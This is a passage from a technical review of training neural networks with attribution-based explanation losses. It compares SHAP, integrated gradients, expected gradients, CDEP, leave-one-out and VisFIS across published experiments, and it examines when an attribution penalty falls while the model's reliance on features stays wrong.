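| AlexNet | 79.21 | 78.54 | 79.0 | 1.2 |
| VGG16 | 90.44 | 90.25 | 97.8 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56 | 91.12 | 93.8 | 0.0 |

They describe the loss of accuracy as marginal. That is fair for VGG16, but the ResNet-50's error rate rose by about a fifth, from 7.44 to 8.88 percent.

They also compared attributions on the AlexNet without biases. They blurred pixels, starting with those that supported the correct class least, and measured how high that class's logit stayed. Input times gradient scored 7.38, the same as integrated gradients with 128 points. Expected gradients with one draw scored 5.41, the plain gradient 3.87 and random attributions 3.81.

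To test their method in training, Hesse and colleagues repeated an experiment by Erion and colleagues in which a model learns to predict whether patients will be alive ten years later, with a penalty that encourages sparse attributions. They used 200 random training sets of 100 patients each. Their method had the highest average AUC among those that need only one gradient. Expected gradients needed about 32 draws to match it and did slightly better with more. The comparison may understate how well expected gradients perform, because Hesse and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ for one draw and kept the same value for larger numbers of draws.

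They then timed a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A training step took 1.12 seconds using expected gradients with 32 draws and 0.0086 seconds with their method, a 130-fold difference. Memory use was 14.57 gigabytes with expected gradients and 4.21 with their method. But the 32 draws come from the mortality task, and image models may not need as many, since Erion and colleagues trained theirs with one. The number of draws also doesn't explain the whole gap. Etmann's way of counting operations gives only about a 26-fold difference for a 50-layer network, so the implementation or the tiny batch of two images may account for the rest.

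The method has several limits:

- **Baseline:** It works only with a baseline of zero, so features close to zero tend to get small attributions. Subtracting a chosen input from all the data before training makes that input the baseline, but the network's output there is then always zero.
- **Architecture:** Every layer has to scale with its input. ReLU, leaky ReLU, average pooling and max pooling do, but softplus and GeLU don't, so the method can't use the smooth activations that help double backpropagation. Standard transformers don't qualify either, because their softmax attention doesn't scale this way.
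- **Contrast:** Dimming an image towards zero never changes the predicted class. Hesse and colleagues present this as an advantage, and their AlexNet without biases kept its accuracy on low-contrast images. It is a drawback if overall brightness carries information.

Removing biases also doesn't bring integrated gradients closer to SHAP. The earlier network that calculates the minimum of two features has no biases, and the two methods still give different attributions for it.

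### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition scores a chosen group of features by splitting the values in each layer into a part $\beta$ that comes from the group and a part $\gamma$ for everything else. It carries both parts forward to the output, where $\beta$ is the group's score. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduces CDEP, which penalises the distance between this score and a target. Because the score comes from a forward pass and doesn't use input gradients, ordinary backpropagation can differentiate it.

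However, the contextual decomposition score can miss a feature that switches a unit off. For a ReLU unit, the usual rule sets the group's new part to $\max(0, \beta)$. For example, if $f(x) = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and the input is (1, 2), the second feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, and its SHAP value is −0.5. But its contextual decomposition score is $\max(0, -2) = 0$, so a penalty on that score would have no effect.

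The main advantage is that a group can have a different score from its individual features. In ColorMNIST, every digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are inverted in the test. A single pixel shows colour but not shape, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the scores of single pixels and left larger groups alone. They also tried Decoy MNIST:

| Test accuracy (%) | No penalty | CDEP | Input gradient | Expected gradients |
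|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | 0.2 | 31.0 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 97.8 |

On ColorMNIST, where guessing gives 10 percent accuracy, expected gradients reached that level only when the penalty was strong enough to make the model predict the same class every time. CDEP did better but still misclassified most of the digits.

Rieger and colleagues also trained a skin cancer classifier on photographs in which about half of the benign cases, and none of the malignant ones, show a coloured patch. Using CDEP to penalise the importance given to the patches raised the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.60, while removing images with patches from the training data gave 0.58. An input-gradient penalty lowered the score to 0.44, but memory limits restricted that run to a small batch and a low learning rate, and prevented a wider search for good settings.

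Rieger and colleagues did not test expected gradients on this task, citing its "prohibitively slow training and large memory requirements". Erion and colleagues dispute this. When they ran the published CDEP code on the same data and trained the whole VGG-16 network, expected gradients ran faster than CDEP and used less memory. They attribute CDEP's apparent speed to Rieger and colleagues having frozen all but the last few layers and computed the frozen layers' outputs in advance.

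The CDEP paper's own measurements on Decoy MNIST, where the whole network was trained, support Erion and colleagues. An epoch took 17.1 seconds with CDEP and 17.8 with expected gradients, but CDEP used about 50 percent more memory. Rieger and colleagues also overstate the difficulty of gradient penalties when they say exact optimisation is often intractable. In the same tests, an epoch took 11.2 seconds with the input-gradient penalty, compared with 4.7 for ordinary training.

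Erion and colleagues accept that CDEP will probably be faster if it has to score only a few groups, most of the network is frozen, and the method supports the architecture. CDEP needs a separate rule for each type of layer. Scoring all $d$ features separately also takes $d$ extra forward passes, which rules out CDEP for a smoothness penalty on every pixel of a large image.

### Leave-one-out scores

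A leave-one-out score is the change in a model's output when a baseline value replaces one feature. Computing it takes one extra model output per feature, and training through it takes only ordinary backpropagation. A developer can score just a few features at each step, as *VisFIS* does, without changing what the scores mean, whereas doing this with KernelSHAP would change their meaning.

The opposite method, keep-one-in, replaces every feature except one and compares the output with the baseline output. In the small model, the leave-one-out scores are $a + c$ and $c$, and the keep-one-in scores are $a$ and 0. With two features, each feature's SHAP value is the average of its two scores.

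Leave-one-out counts interactions more than once and misses redundancy. In the table, the first two models are evaluated at the input (1, 1), where both features get the same score. The third is the saturating example at $x = 2$. All baselines are zero.

| Model | Input gradient | Leave-one-out | Keep-one-in | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ (both features needed) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
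| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ (either is enough) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row is a problem for training. If a hospital's logo and a scanner's label each reveal the diagnosis, removing either one alone changes nothing, so a leave-one-out penalty is zero even though the model relies entirely on these two shortcuts. Removing both at once solves this, because the output falls from 1 to 0. If an annotator has marked a whole region as irrelevant, the developer can replace the entire region and penalise the change, which requires computing only one extra output.

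### Attention weights

Many networks contain attention weights, which set how much information the network takes from each word or image region. The forward pass computes them anyway, so a penalty on them adds almost no computation and needs only ordinary backpropagation.

An attention weight alone doesn't measure a contribution, because the network multiplies it by a value computed from the word or region. A weight of 0.1 on a value of 5 contributes more than a weight of 0.9 on a value of 0.1. If a penalty halves the weight on a shortcut, training can double the value and leave the prediction unchanged. The weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. In models with several layers, earlier layers may already have mixed information from different words.

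*VisFIS* tried training on the attention weights of an image question-answering model but dropped the idea after early experiments, even though those weights scored well as explanations of the model after training.

### When to train on something other than SHAP

SHAP has no special advantage as a signal for training a model to ignore a feature. Except for attention weights, all the methods above give zero to a feature that has no effect on the output. In a linear model with a zero baseline, the SHAP value, the integrated gradient and the leave-one-out score all equal the feature's weight times its value, and the input gradient is the weight itself. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) likewise reports that every attribution penalty it compares reaches the same optimum in the linear case. For a non-linear model, the choice between SHAP and a method that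 needs less compute depends on whether that method's score can be zero while the model still uses the feature.

For a marked region or a short list of forbidden features, it is usually best to start by replacing them all at once. This detects redundancy within the group and needs no second derivatives. The input gradient suits continuous features when small changes should not affect the prediction, but it is a poor choice for yes-or-no features. If the loss needs a score for every pixel or gene, expected gradients is more practical than SHAP, and a network without bias terms takes even less compute if a zero baseline makes sense.

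SHAP is the better training signal when the target is about the size or order of SHAP values, such as "income should count twice as much as age", because other attribution methods can give different sizes and orders.

SHAP can also guide training without being differentiated. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) uses an attribution method that selects and orders image regions to find the ones a model relies on outside the intended area, then constrains only those regions. A developer could similarly compute SHAP values outside the computation graph, pick the unwanted features with the largest values, and penalise the change in output when those features are replaced.

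Whichever signal the developer uses, they should use the same held-out examples and background data to compute the SHAP values reported before and after training. Otherwise the values can change even if the model's reliance on the features hasn't changed.

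## Does training on explanations improve models?

Training on explanations has improved predictions in several experiments, mainly when training data were scarce or the test data differed from the training data. On ordinary test data, it has usually changed accuracy little and sometimes reduced it. Some of the gains come from penalties or altered inputs that would help even without correct information about which features matter, so experiments need controls to show whether that information contributed.

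### Smooth attributions and noisy images

Erion and colleagues tested three penalties on expected gradients in 2019. The first was their smoothness penalty for images. They trained VGG-16 networks from scratch, with and without the penalty, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, and then added random noise to the test images. At high noise levels, the networks trained with the penalty were on average more than twice as accurate as those trained without it, over five training runs of each kind.

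However, accuracy on clean images fell from 93 to 85 percent. Erion and colleagues had allowed a drop of up to 10 percent when they chose the penalty's weight $\lambda$. With a limit of 1 percent, clean accuracy was 92.5 percent and the gain in robustness was modest. They did not compare the penalty with training on noisy images, which is a simpler way to make a network robust to noise.

Erion and colleagues also applied the smoothness penalty to plain input gradients. With the 10 percent limit, this gave much less robustness than expected gradients. With the 1 percent limit, both gave a small improvement. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, they describe the two methods as similar. Clean accuracy there fell from 99.3 percent to 98.9 percent with plain gradients and to 98.4 percent with expected gradients. The search for $\lambda$ tried only one value per factor of ten, so the two methods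 may have lost different amounts of accuracy in exchange for their robustness.

On ImageNet, Erion and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained VGG-16 with the same penalty. The attribution maps became clearer, but accuracy fell from 70.9 to 69.9 percent after one epoch, then to 67.4 percent after another quarter of an epoch with $\lambda$ doubled.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, from May 2026, reports a similar trade-off for a different goal, keeping attributions stable when the image changes slightly. The method with the most stable attributions lost validation accuracy. Reducing the model's curvature indirectly made attributions about as stable as penalising curvature directly, with roughly a quarter of the training compute.

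### A gene network for predicting drug response

Erion and colleagues' second penalty did improve ordinary test performance. They used the gene activity of 218 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia to predict how strongly 145 cancer drugs act on the patients' tumour cells. They took a network of genes that work together from a public database, and the penalty encouraged linked genes to have attributions of similar size.

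The penalised model predicted drug response in new patients better than an ordinary neural network, with a p-value of 0.002 over ten training runs of each. Erion and colleagues then checked several other explanations for the gain:

- **Any graph might help.** They replaced the gene network with a random one that had the same number of links. The result did not differ significantly from training without a penalty (p = 0.23).
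- **Longer training might help.** The penalised model had received five extra epochs. The same extra training without the penalty made no significant difference (p = 0.76).
- **Plain gradients might be enough.** The same gene-network penalty on plain gradients gave no significant improvement.

These are good controls, but all the runs used the same division of patients, with only about 44 in the test set. The p-values therefore reflect how much results vary between training runs, not between groups of patients. Erion and colleagues also compared using the random network with using no penalty, but did not report a direct test of the real network against the random one.

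The improvement may come more from the biological information than from the attributions. When Erion and colleagues used the gene network to regularise the weights of a linear model, its predictions also improved substantially.

The penalised network's most important genes were linked to 155 known biological pathways, compared with 2 for the ordinary network. This is weaker evidence that the model learned better biology, because the penalty is designed to spread credit across related genes. An ordinary network can predict equally well from one gene in each group, in which case its most important genes are linked to few pathways.

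### Sparse models from 100 patients

The third experiment was the ten-year mortality prediction that Hesse and colleagues later repeated. Erion and colleagues trained each network on 100 patients from a US health survey, tuned it on another 100 and tested it on the rest of the 13,000. They repeated this 200 times with new samples. The penalty favoured a high Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is high when a few features have most of the total attribution.

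The Gini penalty on expected gradients gave better predictions and sparser models than the standard alternatives. The table shows the t-statistic for the difference in AUC across the 200 samples, where a larger number means a clearer advantage for this penalty.

| Compared with | t-statistic |
|---|---|
| ℓ₁ penalty on all the network's weights | 4.3 |
| ℓ₁ penalty on expected gradients | 11.5 |
| Gini penalty on plain gradients | 15.1 |
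| ℓ₁ penalty on plain gradients | 18.3 |
| No penalty | 22.2 |

Both the attribution method and the form of the penalty mattered. A model can lower an ℓ₁ penalty by shrinking all its attributions, whereas the Gini coefficient depends only on how the total attribution is divided among features.

The closest competitor, though, was an ordinary penalty on the weights, which uses no attributions. A t-statistic of 4.3 over 200 samples means the attribution penalty's average advantage was about 0.3 standard deviations of the difference between the two methods. If the differences are normally distributed, the attribution penalty would win on about 62 percent of samples. The 200 samples come from the same 13,000 patients, so they are not fully independent.

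Saadallah's SHAP-guided LightGBM (2025) had a similar aim but showed less benefit. On the regression datasets, $R^2$, the share of variation the model explains, was 0.83 with and without the SHAP penalties. On the classification datasets, a single decision tree made worse predictions than the SHAP-guided model but had more concentrated SHAP values, with an entropy of 1.25 compared with 1.65.

### Human annotations for questions about images

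*VisFIS*, from 2022, trains models to answer questions about images using annotations of the regions that matter. It uses three datasets. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes with exact annotations. GQA has natural images, with annotations derived from how the questions were constructed. The annotations in VQA-HAT show which parts of a blurred image people needed to reveal with a mouse.

Each dataset has two test sets. One has the same mix of question types as the training data, and the other, labeled "shifted" in the table, has a very different mix. Models that learn to guess an answer from the first few words of a question tend to do badly on the shifted set.

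| Accuracy (%) | CLEVR-XAI, same mix | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA, shifted | VQA-HAT, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.37 | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Hiding random regions | 71.72 | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| VisFIS | 72.82 | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS with random annotations | 69.70 | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

The second row shows the best method that doesn't use annotations. It trains the model to answer correctly even when random parts of the image are missing. On shifted CLEVR-XAI, it beat all five earlier annotation-based methods in the comparison, which scored 35.4 to 38.3 percent.

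The last row shows that the gain depends on correct annotations. This control matters because Shrestha and colleagues found in 2020 that earlier methods for this task improved accuracy even with random annotations. Those methods apparently worked as general regularisation, without teaching the model which regions to use.

The 7-point gain on CLEVR-XAI is probably larger than usual. With three other random splits of the same data, VisFIS improved accuracy on the shifted questions by 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 points. For LXMERT, a stronger model that starts from pretrained weights, the gain was 1.1 points, from 73.8 to 74.8 percent. The benefit also varied with the amount of data. On GQA, annotations helped most when there were between 10,000 and 300,000 training questions.

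### Separating explanations from altered images

VisFIS adds four terms to the task loss, and only two of them use attributions. The alignment term encourages attributions that resemble the human annotations, and the invariance term penalises attributions on regions marked as unimportant. The other two terms use the model's outputs on altered images. The sufficiency term trains the model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, and the uncertainty term discourages confident answers when only unimportant regions are visible.

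On the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions, different combinations gave the following results:

| Terms added to the task loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 36.80 |
| Invariance | 38.88 |
| Uncertainty | 38.34 |
| Sufficiency | 40.91 |
| Alignment | 41.61 |
| Sufficiency and uncertainty | 41.54 |
| Sufficiency and alignment | 41.63 |
| All four | 43.78 |

Alignment alone gives 4.8 of the 7 points. But the two altered-image terms together give 4.7 points without any attributions, so training can get much of the annotations' benefit without differentiating an explanation. The benefits overlap. Adding alignment to sufficiency brings only 0.7 points, and adding both attribution terms to both altered-image terms brings 2.2.

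*VisFIS* also randomises the annotations for one term at a time while keeping the correct ones for the others. Accuracy falls from 43.78 percent to 36.70 when the sufficiency term uses random annotations, to 39.58 for alignment and to 41.87 for uncertainty, but rises slightly to 44.20 for invariance. The invariance term therefore seems to help by shrinking some attributions, regardless of which ones.

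Using random annotations as a baseline can also exaggerate the value of correct ones. With a fixed random mask, the sufficiency term trains the model to give the right answer from regions that may not contain the evidence for it, which harms the model. That is why VisFIS with random annotations does worse than ordinary training. Comparing training with and without a term gives a better estimate of its benefit.

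### Comparing attribution methods in VisFIS

*VisFIS* first compares attribution methods by using the alignment term alone and measuring accuracy on held-out CLEVR-XAI questions with the same mix as the training data. Expected gradients had the highest accuracy.

| Attribution method | Best accuracy, alignment term alone (%) |
|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 71.80 |
| SHAP | 71.18 |
| Keep-one-in | 71.16 |
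| Average Effect | 71.15 |
| Leave-one-out | 71.11 |
| Attention weights | 71.07 |
| Plain gradients | 71.03 |

Giving expected gradients or SHAP more computation per explanation made little difference.

With all four terms, the order changed. Plain gradients reached 72.55 percent, expected gradients 72.43 and keep-one-in 71.92, so *VisFIS* uses plain gradients for its main results. It does not report SHAP in this second comparison.

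These differences are small. The second comparison averages five training runs, and the confidence intervals for similar models in the main experiment are about ±0.6 points. The plain gradients explained the correct class, whereas the expected gradients explained the predicted class, so the comparison changed both the type of gradients and the class being explained. The weights of the attribution terms also came from earlier tuning with leave-one-out, and other methods might have done better with weights tuned for them.

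### Training explainers to agree

In 2023, Schwarzschild and colleagues instead used a loss called PEAR to train models so that two explainers, in this case plain gradients and integrated gradients, give similar explanations. They tested it on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each: bank marketing, California housing and electricity.

On test examples from the housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two explainers used in the training loss rose from 87 to 96 percent. Agreement also improved between explainers that the loss did not use, rising from 56 to 79 percent for LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input.

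The table shows the cost in accuracy. A higher $\lambda$ gives more weight to agreement.

| Accuracy (%) | Bank marketing | California housing | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 74.4 | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Network, λ = 0 | 79.1 | 84.9 | 81.3 |
| Network, λ = 0.5 | 79.0 | 83.2 | 80.1 |
| Network, λ = 0.75 | 77.9 | 82.5 | 79.0 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider a drop in accuracy acceptable if the network still beats a linear model, which is easy to explain without special training. The housing result is less impressive by that standard, because the network started only 3.3 points above the linear model and lost half of that lead at $\lambda = 0.5$. When the loss function used only the correlation of the raw attributions, without ranks, accuracy fell to 80.3 percent, below the linear model. The table may also understate the drop in accuracy, because the networks with $\lambda$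 of 0.5 or more trained for 50 epochs and the ordinary ones for 30.

Agreement might rise simply because the model becomes more linear. If the slope is the same everywhere between the baseline and the input, the plain gradient equals the average gradient that integrated gradients uses. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues drew planes, each through three random test examples, fitted a linear function to the model's output on each plane and measured the error. The error fell as $\lambda$ rose, so the models became more linear.

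They then made other networks more linear with weight decay, which penalises large weights. On the electricity data, the linear fit improved by a similar amount, but agreement between explainers hardly changed. Greater linearity on these planes is therefore not enough to raise agreement. However, the PEAR loss acts on the lines between the baseline and each input, and a plane through three test examples need not contain those lines. Linearity along those lines could still explain the higher agreement.

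Higher agreement is useful only if it helps people who read the explanations. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test this with users, but they name it as future work.

### Text classifiers and language models

Results for text are mixed. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a language model to classify the sentiment of movie-review sentences, using a loss that compared the model's attributions with the words people considered important. They ran each version with 15 random seeds and tested it on several other collections of reviews.

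| F1 score | Original dataset | Movies | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Loss on top-layer attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 |
| Loss on input times gradient | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 |

The loss made no real difference on the original dataset. It helped somewhat on the other datasets, especially when it used attention weights, and much of the average gain came from fewer runs generalising badly. But other attribution methods showed hardly any change in the model's reliance on the marked words, so greater reliance on those words probably doesn't explain the gain.

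Forcing the explanation loss to stay low made predictions worse. With input times gradient, the average score on Movies fell to 75.8, with large differences between runs.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained the attention weights of four small language models (110 to 160 million parameters) to match human annotations on six datasets. The effect varied by model and task, with no consistent benefit across models. BERT, the oldest of the four, improved at recognising arguments about new topics.

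They also looked for a way to predict when annotations would help. The experiments did not support the idea that the most useful annotations are those from which a model can already predict the right label without the rest of the text. A developer may therefore have to train with the annotations to find out whether they are useful.

The earlier results that Kamp and colleagues review are just as uneven. One study found accuracy gains of 0.4 to 3 percent on three tasks, while another, using eye-tracking data, found mostly no improvement. They also mention work from 2024 that trained the attention of larger models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but its aim was to produce better explanations.

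Language models can also be trained on explanations written in ordinary sentences, without any attribution loss. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned models on answers and written explanations and found better performance on several datasets. Performance also improved when random tokens replaced words in the explanations. So, as with the older image-question methods, a gain from explanations doesn't prove that the model learned from their content.

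Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, studied whether explanations of hate-speech classifiers match human judgment equally well for different targeted groups. They used 20,148 social media posts in which annotators had marked the words that justified each label. Their method adds two parts to the RoBERTa language model, one that learns to predict the marked words and an adversary that predicts the targeted group from the model's internal representation. Training makes the adversary's prediction harder.

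| Training | Accuracy (%) | Match between SHAP and marked words | Largest gap in match between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 74.8 | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| With marked words | 75.6 | 0.50 | 0.043 |
| With adversary | 75.9 | 0.49 | 0.028 |
| With both | 76.3 | 0.52 | 0.020 |

The match is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if the marked words have the highest SHAP values. Predicting the marked words improved the match most, but the adversary narrowed the gap between groups more.

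Talukdar and colleagues apply the loss to a separate output that predicts the marked words and use SHAP and integrated gradients only to measure the result, so their study does not test training on SHAP values. It does suggest that annotations can improve explanations without the computation needed to differentiate them.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because RoBERTa's accuracy without the additions is 74.8 percent in this table but 69.2 percent in the paper's main comparison. The full method therefore gains either 1.5 or 7 points, depending on which baseline is used. Talukdar and colleagues don't report how much either figure varies across repeated runs. For BERT, they report a gap of 0.08 between groups under integrated gradients, but the scores they list for the best and worst groups differ by 0.11.

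### Do better attributions train better models?

Erion et al. and Hesse et al. both found that more accurate attributions led to better predictions. *VisFIS* found plain gradients good enough, though this conflicts with the other finding less than it seems to.

The altered-image terms in the full VisFIS loss train the model on what happens when whole regions disappear, so they can make up for a plain gradient missing such large changes. When alignment was the only added term, expected gradients did better than plain gradients by about 0.8 points, which fits the results of the other two groups.

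The type of input may also matter. Many features in the mortality data are yes-or-no answers, which plain gradients handle badly because of saturation, while the image regions in VisFIS are continuous. But input type can't be the whole explanation, because plain gradients also failed to help with drug response, where the gene measurements are continuous.

On other image tasks, neither method is consistently better. Erion and colleagues saw little difference on CIFAR-10 when they allowed only a small loss of accuracy. Rieger and colleagues got mixed results on digits.

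None of these studies shows that attributions closer to exact SHAP values train better models. Only *VisFIS* trained on SHAP itself, and SHAP did worse than expected gradients there. But its SHAP estimates used few model outputs per explanation and often left out interactions between regions, so the result is weak evidence about how well accurate SHAP values would work.

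## Can the explanation loss fall while the model's reliance stays wrong?

Yes. An explanation loss measures attributions, and these can reach their target while the model still depends on its features in the wrong way. The small model from the earlier sections, $f(x) = a\,x_1 + c\,x_1x_2^2$ with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), gives an exact example. Suppose a developer wants the two features to have equal SHAP values but trains on integrated gradients, with the penalty

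$$\Omega = (\mathrm{IG}_1 - \mathrm{IG}_2)^2 = \left(a - \frac{c}{3}\right)^2.$$

The table compares two settings of the parameters:

| Parameters | Integrated gradients | Penalty | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, c = 4/3 | 4/9, 8/9 | 0.198 | 2/3, 2/3 |
| a = 1/3, c = 1 | 2/3, 2/3 | 0 | 5/6, 1/2 |

Both settings output 4/3, so if that is the correct answer, the task loss is zero for both. Training that starts from the first row will end at the second. The penalty falls to zero, and the SHAP values go from equal to unequal. More random draws or a completeness check would not reveal the problem, because the integrated gradients here are already exact.

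There are three reasons the explanation loss can fall while the model's reliance stays wrong. The attribution used in training may differ from SHAP, the smooth loss may differ from the rank or sign it replaces, and SHAP values themselves may not reflect what the model relies on.

### When only the trained attribution changes

In a deep network, training can change the part that an attribution measures and leave the rest mostly unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues tested for this in their sentiment classifiers by scoring how well each attribution method separated the words people had marked from the other words, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

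| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Loss on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Loss on attention rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Loss on attention rollout, kept close to its minimum | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers. ALTI and DecompX also follow each word's influence through the whole network, and no model was trained on them.

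Applying the loss to top-layer attention more than doubled the score for that explanation method but hardly changed the scores for the others. Scores for individual layers improved only at the top. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model could lower the loss while still using unmarked words in lower layers.

An explanation loss on attention rollout is harder to satisfy this way because rollout covers every layer. With an ordinary weighting of the two losses, the rollout score barely changed. When Ferreira and colleagues forced the explanation loss to stay low, all four scores rose, but the F1 score on the original dataset fell from 94.4 to 91.1. If the explanation loss drops easily, the attribution may therefore cover too little of the model. Saturation can also make the input gradient small for features the model relies on.

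### When a smooth loss replaces a rank or sign

A ranking loss can fall without changing the order of the features. Suppose two features have SHAP values of 0.5 and 0.3, and the second should rank first. With Blondel and colleagues' method and $\varepsilon = 1$, their soft ranks are 1.4 and 1.6. The squared distance from the target ranks, 2 and 1, is 0.72. If training halves both SHAP values, the soft ranks become 1.45 and 1.55 and the loss falls to 0.605, but the order is still wrong.

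The tanh loss for signs has the same problem. If an attribution should be positive, moving it from −0.2 to −0.1 lowers the loss without changing the sign.

The remedy is to measure the actual ranks and signs on held-out examples. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this for their agreement loss, PEAR, by reporting all six hard agreement metrics.

### What SHAP values can miss

Even exact SHAP values can hide a feature that the model uses. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct a model that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. Their data form a ring, but three equally common rows are enough to show the problem:

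| Input (x₁, x₂) | In the data | Output | SHAP value of x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | No | 5 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | No | −5 | −3 |
| (2, 0) | No | 0 | 0 |

The first two inputs differ only in $x_1$, and the output changes from −1 to 1, so the model uses $x_1$. But the marginal SHAP calculation also runs the model on combinations that never occur. At (0, 0), fixing $x_1$ at 0 first raises the average output from 0 to 1, because one of the three hybrids is (0, 1). Fixing it after $x_2$ lowers the average from 0 to −1. These two effects average to zero, so a penalty on the SHAP value of $x_1$ would be zero.

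As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also propose shuffling each column of the data independently before calculating SHAP values. The shuffled data include the missing combinations, and the mean absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ rises from 0 to 2/3 on average. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination that shuffling can produce, the model ignores that feature on all of them.

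The guarantee is much weaker for small values that aren't exactly zero. Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on shuffled data is at most $\epsilon$. Then some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. With 30 features and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 0.9, which is uninformative because always predicting 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.25. The bound also describes errors on the shuffled data, which may differ from errors on real inputs.

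Conditional SHAP values avoid these combinations but can credit a correlated feature that the model ignores.

Some critics reject SHAP values on logical grounds. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. For example, a model might output 1 if at least one of two binary features is 1. At the input (1, 0), the first feature alone guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant. Yet if the background data contain all four possible inputs equally often, the second feature has a SHAP value of −1/8.

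That value makes sense, because learning that the second feature is 0 makes an output of 1 less likely. But the paper also proves that irrelevant features can have larger Shapley values than relevant ones. A follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), answers the defence that relevance and Shapley values measure different things by arguing that a value of zero for a crucial feature will mislead people whatever its technical meaning. For training, which measure matters depends on the requirement. If a decision must never depend on a certain feature, a low SHAP value for that feature does not show that the requirement has been met.

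In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove more broadly that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to beat random guessing at some tasks, including finding spurious features. The result doesn't show that this happens with a typical model. They add that for a clearly defined task, running the model many times can work better than a complex attribution method.

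### Rankings of correlated features

A theorem from May 2026 limits what any ranking can offer when features are correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider three properties of a ranking of features by overall importance:

- A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- A stable ranking stays the same when someone retrains the model.
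- A complete ranking decides every pair, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions.)

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A complete ranking must place one of the two above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the models.

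The argument depends mostly on its assumption. Caraker and colleagues argue that this assumption holds when the features are interchangeable in the data and training is random, with no built-in preference for either feature.

Their experiments suggest that the problem is common. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48 percent of comparisons between tree models trained with different random seeds. With neural networks, 87 percent of all feature pairs swapped ranks in more than a tenth of comparisons. Only 11 percent did so when the researchers kept one network and reran KernelSHAP with new background samples, so most of the instability came from the models. Of 77 public datasets, 68 percent had unstable rankings.

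Correlation alone does not make a pair of features unstable. In a set of Lending Club loans, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important than the other.

*RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi et al., 2026) found similar instability in a cancer dataset with many genes and few patients. Three train-test splits gave different top genes, although all three models classified the test patients perfectly.

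Caraker and colleagues also prove that conditional SHAP values don't solve the problem if the correlated features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure. Two of their simulations conflict on how different the effects must be for conditional SHAP to solve it. At a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.5, the ranking flips 40 percent of the time in one simulation and never in the other. They acknowledge that the software they tested only approximates conditional SHAP.

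They do not blame SHAP, which they say correctly calculates Shapley values for each model. In their tests, 41 percent of feature pairs were unstable with SHAP, compared with 91 percent with permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and measures the loss of accuracy.

Their remedy is to average SHAP values over many trained models and accept ties. On synthetic data, averaging 25 models reduced swaps within correlated groups to below 1 percent. The two tumour measures still swapped 30 percent of the time with 25 models and never with 50. But there were only 50 models, so the ensembles of 50 may have been identical. Xiang and colleagues also combine results from repeated refits. In a simulation with 10 useful features among 1,000, a single SHAP run put four of the useful ones in the top 12, while combining 10 refits put eight there. But an average over models describes what training tends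 to produce, and may not describe the one model in use.

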